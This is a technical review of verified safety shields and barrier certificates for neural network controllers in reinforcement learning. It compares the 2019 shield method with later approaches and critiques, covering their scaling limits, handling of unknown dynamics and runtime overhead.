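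Wang and Zhu prove that a shielded run is safe at step t with probability at least (1 − δ)^t, where the chance of the true next state falling outside the band is less than δ in every state and for every action. If δ is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. To guarantee 95% after 100 steps, δ must be no more than about one in 2,000. The real system may do much better than these bounds, since a state outside the band may still be safe.

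Wang and Zhu assume that δ is small when there is enough data, but they do not say how much data is enough or how to calculate δ from it. The error band is based on the largest error seen so far, but later errors may be larger, especially when an improved controller visits states that earlier ones never reached. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with conformal prediction, which sets the width of the error band from errors measured on separate data.

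Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. They plot the safety violations as curves and describe them as "nearly zero" after the first, unprotected round. The only overall figure they give is that VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, another shielding method that learns its model. This is a weaker claim than the earlier one of no violations, which applied when the equations were known rather than learned.

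In nine of the ten tasks, VELM earned about as much reward as a standard algorithm that did not account for safety. The exception was a seven-variable model of a molecular network, whose runs start close to the unsafe region. The shield overrode 49% of the learned controller's actions on this task, compared with 1% to 26% on the others. On average, fitting the formulas took 9% of the running time and building the shield took 28%.

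The "real" environments in these tests were simulators whose equations were hidden from VELM. Simulators suit symbolic regression because the motion of a simulated cart and pole, for example, follows the kind of short formula it searches for. Worn gears or a slipping tyre may not follow any such formula. The error band would then have to be wider, and the verified region would shrink.

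## Scaling limits and the judgement of other researchers

The 2019 method produced shields for a platoon with 16 state variables and an oscillator with 18. Zhu and colleagues write that an older way of building shields, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes a safe region by solving a differential equation, is limited to about five dimensions. They add that older tools that build shields by dividing the state space into cells often take hours on systems with only four. They consider their own method more promising for high-dimensional systems. How well it scales depends on the size of the barrier certificate and on whether the dynamics are linear.

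### Why certificates grow

A barrier certificate of degree d has one coefficient for every product of state variables whose total degree is at most d. With n variables, the number of coefficients is

C(n + d, d) = (n + d)! / (n! × d!)

For the pendulum, with n = 2 and d = 4, this gives 15 coefficients. Zhu and colleagues tried three degrees on three systems and allowed two hours for each search. The table shows their results alongside the coefficient counts.

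| System | State variables | Degree | Coefficients | Verification time | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 | 6 | none found in 2 hours | – | – |
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 | 15 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.8% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 8 | 45 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.8% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 2 | 15 | none found in 2 hours | – | – |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 70 | 24.0 s | 128,851 | 7.0% |
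| Self-driving car | 4 | 8 | 495 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.9% |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 2 | 153 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.4% |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 4 | 4,845 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.2% |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 8 | 735,471 | none found in 2 hours | – | – |

The degree-2 searches for the pendulum and the self-driving car failed even though they had few unknowns, probably because no polynomial that simple marks out a suitable region. The platoon's degree-8 search failed because the solver could not find a suitable polynomial in time. One almost certainly exists, since the degree-4 certificate is also a degree-8 certificate whose extra coefficients are all zero.

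Higher degrees also bring little benefit in these tests. For the car, going from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced interventions by 4% but nearly quadrupled the overhead, because the shield has to evaluate the polynomial at every step. Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the intervention counts are much higher in these tests than in the main experiments, where the platoon's shield intervened 1,080 times.

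The solver's workload grows even faster than the number of coefficients. To show that a polynomial of degree 8 is a sum of squares, the solver searches for a symmetric matrix with one row for every product of variables of degree 4 or less. With 16 variables, this matrix has 4,845 rows and about 11.7 million distinct entries, compared with 153 rows and about 11,800 entries for a polynomial of degree 4. Solvers can sometimes use a problem's structure to shrink these matrices, but the platoon result suggests that this did not help enough.

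Nonlinear dynamics make the problem harder still, because the prover has to compare the certificate's value before and after a step. If both the dynamics and the controller are linear, the next state is a linear function of the current one, so E(s′) has the same degree as E(s). But the Duffing oscillator's equations contain x³, so a degree-4 certificate becomes a polynomial of degree 12 after one step. With two variables, that polynomial has 91 coefficients instead of 15, which is manageable, but with 16 variables it would have about 30 million.

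The large 2019 systems mostly avoid this problem. Zhu and colleagues took the platoon model from a paper on "disturbed linear systems". They do not say whether the 18-variable oscillator is linear, but 16 of its variables belong to a signal-smoothing filter, and such filters are usually linear. None of the other twelve systems has more than four variables. The 2019 results therefore do not show that the method can handle a strongly nonlinear system with 16 variables.

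Zhu's later methods use reachability analysis, which does not need a polynomial that covers a whole region. He and Wang used it to verify controllers for systems such as the six-variable quadrotor in VEL-∞ and the seven-variable molecular network in VELM. These methods have other limits. For example, VEL's proofs cover only very small sets of initial states.

### Responses to the 2019 shield

The 2019 paper won a distinguished paper award at PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages. Six years later, Shi and colleagues still used its method as the baseline for Aegis, and ran it themselves on eight systems. The unprotected networks failed in 79 of 1,000 runs on average, and the networks with the 2019 shield never failed. Three of the failure counts for unprotected networks (182, 47 and 41) are identical to figures in the 2019 paper, so the replication may not be fully independent,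 but it shows that another group could build working shields with the published software.

Shi and colleagues criticise how long these shields take to build, which averaged 337 seconds against 112 for Aegis and rose sharply for larger networks. They suggest that larger networks make the solver's task harder. This is doubtful, because the certificate's size depends on the number of state variables, not the number of neurons. A likelier cause is the copying stage, which runs the network at every simulated step. Zhu and colleagues had already found that running the network took most of the time on their simpler benchmarks.

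Another criticism by Shi and colleagues seems mistaken. They write that both Aegis and the 2019 method require the safe region to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two safe states passes only through safe states. This is true of Aegis, which relies on linear programming. In the 2019 paper, however, it is the set of valid certificates that is convex, meaning that the average of two valid certificates is also valid. The region that a certificate marks out can be non-convex. Zhu and colleagues also built a shield for a car with an obstacle in its path, and an obstacle normally makes the set of safe states non-convex.

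Aegis uses a threshold in place of a polynomial, and Shi and colleagues found that the shield's safety depends heavily on how that threshold is chosen. When they chose it at random, the shielded systems failed in 117 of 1,000 runs on average, more often than the networks failed without a shield. The linear formula in these shields was verified, but the proof covers a system that the formula controls all the time, not one that switches between the formula and a network.

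Aegis also loses most of the network's performance advantage. On average, the networks took 13.3 steps to settle the systems, Aegis's linear formulas took 25.1, and the two combined took 23.6. The 2019 shield preserved more of this advantage on some systems, such as the self-driving car.

Aegis also needs an environment model. It builds one by making small changes to the state and the action in simulation and fitting linear equations to the system's responses. The user no longer has to write down the dynamics but must assume that linear equations describe them well. The equations fit well in the tests, with a mean squared error of about 0.00000003 over 5,000 steps. This suggests that the test systems were nearly linear over the states they visited. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for a broader class of nonlinear systems.

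### Checking at runtime instead

Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania objects to verifying controllers in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, he lists the 2019 method among several that can become intractable in high dimensions, because the time needed to prove safety from every state can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

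This objection overstates the scaling problem for Zhu's certificates as long as their degree stays fixed. Dividing each of 16 variables into 100 intervals produces 10³² cells, while a degree-4 certificate in those variables has 4,845 coefficients. The objection applies better to systems that need higher-degree certificates as the number of variables grows.

Bastani also points out that robots meet new surroundings. A proof can cover every arrangement of obstacles only if the obstacles' positions are part of the state. For a car with four state variables, adding five obstacles with two coordinates each increases the state to 14 variables and a degree-4 certificate from 70 coefficients to 3,060. The alternative is to compute a new proof for each arrangement, but the 2019 method took more than six minutes to do this for one obstacle, which is too slow for a moving car. Zhu's later work does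 not solve this problem, because VEL and VEL-∞ also verify a controller for one fixed set of obstacles.

Bastani's own shield checks only the state that the robot is about to enter. It works as follows:

1. It predicts the state that the learned controller's action would lead to.
2. From that state, it simulates a backup controller for up to a fixed number of steps, which was 100 in the experiments.
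3. If the backup reaches a region known to be safe forever without passing through an unsafe state, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup acts.

For a walking robot, the backup might slow the robot to a standstill. The shield doesn't need a proof about this slowdown, because it simulates it each time. The backup can therefore be another neural network.

But Bastani's method still requires some verification in advance. The robot must be able to stay safe once it has come to rest, and many resting positions are unstable, such as that of an upright pole. For these positions, Bastani uses a linear controller and verifies a region around the resting point with sums of squares, the technique used in the 2019 paper. The region can be small, which makes the proof easier but doesn't reduce the number of variables.

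The method also assumes that the dynamics are known and free of random disturbances, and that the robot perceives its surroundings accurately. For dynamics that are not polynomials, Bastani uses polynomial approximations and concedes that his theoretical guarantee then no longer holds. He tested the method only on a cart with a pole, which has four state variables. The learned controller was trained on runs of 200 steps and was safe at that length. On runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe, while the shielded controller remained safe throughout. This supports using a shield but does not show that the method scales better than Zhu's.

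### Shields during training

Xiong and Jagannathan, two of Zhu's 2019 co-authors, tried to reduce the computation needed for verification by separating it from learning. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they first choose and verify a family of linear controllers meant to stabilise the system, then use it as a shield both while the network trains and after deployment. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so they don't have to repeat it when the network changes. They report that the resulting controllers often perform better than unverified ones.

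Other researchers disagree about how well this works. Shi and colleagues credit the method with handling systems that have hundreds of dimensions, but they exclude it from their comparison because, they write, its shields occasionally let unsafe actions through. Xiong and Jagannathan maintain that they gain scalability "without sacrificing correctness guarantees". Shi and colleagues report no experiment that would settle the matter. Zhu took the opposite approach with VEL, which ties training and verification together.

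Anderson, Verma, Dillig and Chaudhuri used a shield during training in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020). According to Shi and colleagues, their system, REVEL, treats the shield's interventions as feedback and improves the controller by imitation. Zhu's 2019 shield did not operate during training, but VELM's does after the first round.

### Objections to the approach as a whole

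Some of the strongest criticism concerns certificates and shields in general and does not mention Zhu. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, argue that certificate methods for discrete time steps "can only approximate continuous time behavior". This criticism applies to the 2019 proof and to VEL-∞, but not to VEL, whose proof also covers the time between control steps.

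They also object to proofs that cover only a limited time, since a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is. In their tests, existing tools for analysing a network together with its surroundings could not guarantee safety for unlimited time, because approximation errors built up. VEL's three infinite-horizon proofs show that reachability analysis can sometimes provide such guarantees, but those proofs cover simple programs that start from small sets of states.

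Their alternative starts from a control envelope, a rule specifying which actions are permitted in each state. For cruise control, the envelope always permits full braking, but it permits other accelerations only if the distance to the car in front and the closing speed satisfy certain inequalities. A person uses a theorem prover to prove that any controller that obeys the envelope will always avoid a collision. The proof is written in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine software with continuous motion. A separate tool then checks whether the neural network chooses a permitted action in every relevant state. If it does, the guarantee applies to the network, and nobody has to analyse the network and the physics together.

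Teuber and colleagues applied this to neural networks that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. They checked eight cases, one for each previous piece of advice, with the other aircraft in level flight. The networks were safe in two cases and unsafe in six. In one of the unsafe cases, the network first advised a climb and then a descent, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The two safety proofs took about 20 minutes each, and mapping all the unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case.

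Unlike the 2019 method, this approach proves something about the neural network itself, so it needs no fallback program. But it relies on an envelope already proved safe, and that proof still needs an environment model. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope for aircraft from earlier research. Network size is also a constraint, as the largest network they verified had 270 neurons. The networks in the main 2019 experiments had 440 to 1,200, but the 2019 proof did not cover them.

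Shields can also be slow. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports a shield that made a navigation controller 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the controller's actions. That shield checks rules in temporal logic, which takes far more computation than evaluating a polynomial. The median overhead in the 2019 experiments was 5.2%, so slowness is a weak objection to Zhu's shield.

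Corsi and colleagues reduce the overhead by verifying in advance where the network obeys the rules and using the shield only elsewhere. This requires neural network verification, which is itself computationally hard. Their rules also concern the network's response to a given input, for example that it must not turn left when there is an obstacle on the left. Teuber and colleagues argue that such checks cannot establish safety by themselves because they leave out how the machine moves.

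The same study offers good evidence that testing is not enough. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 controllers on each of two navigation tasks and examined the five best for each. On the simpler task, in which a particle moves around a two-dimensional grid, none of the five collided with anything in 100 trials, but a verifier found inputs that would make each of them behave unsafely. Teuber and colleagues found a similar problem in a network that steered an airship in the wind. It performed very well in tests but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it could not cope with certain unlikely winds.

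### Unknown dynamics and camera images

The field has made less progress on the environment model than on speed. In 2025, Shi and colleagues wrote that real environments are often complex and have unknown dynamics, which can make it infeasible to verify a shield directly. In 2019, Bastani had left unknown dynamics to future work, along with cases where the robot can observe only part of the state.

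Researchers who learn the dynamics from data can usually guarantee safety only with some probability. This is true of VELM and of the 2026 conformal method of Ma, Kantaros and colleagues.

Camera input makes both the size of the state and the environment model much harder to handle. Shi and colleagues list images and video among the inputs they hope to handle in future, but the systems they have tested have between two and seven inputs. If each pixel of a 64-by-64 greyscale image were a state variable, there would be 4,096 variables, and a degree-4 certificate would have about 12 trillion coefficients. The designer would also need equations for how each pixel changes when the robot moves, which depends on the lighting, the weather and everything else in view. A second neural network could avoid this by estimating positions and speeds from the image, but the proof would then depend on the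 accuracy of those estimates.
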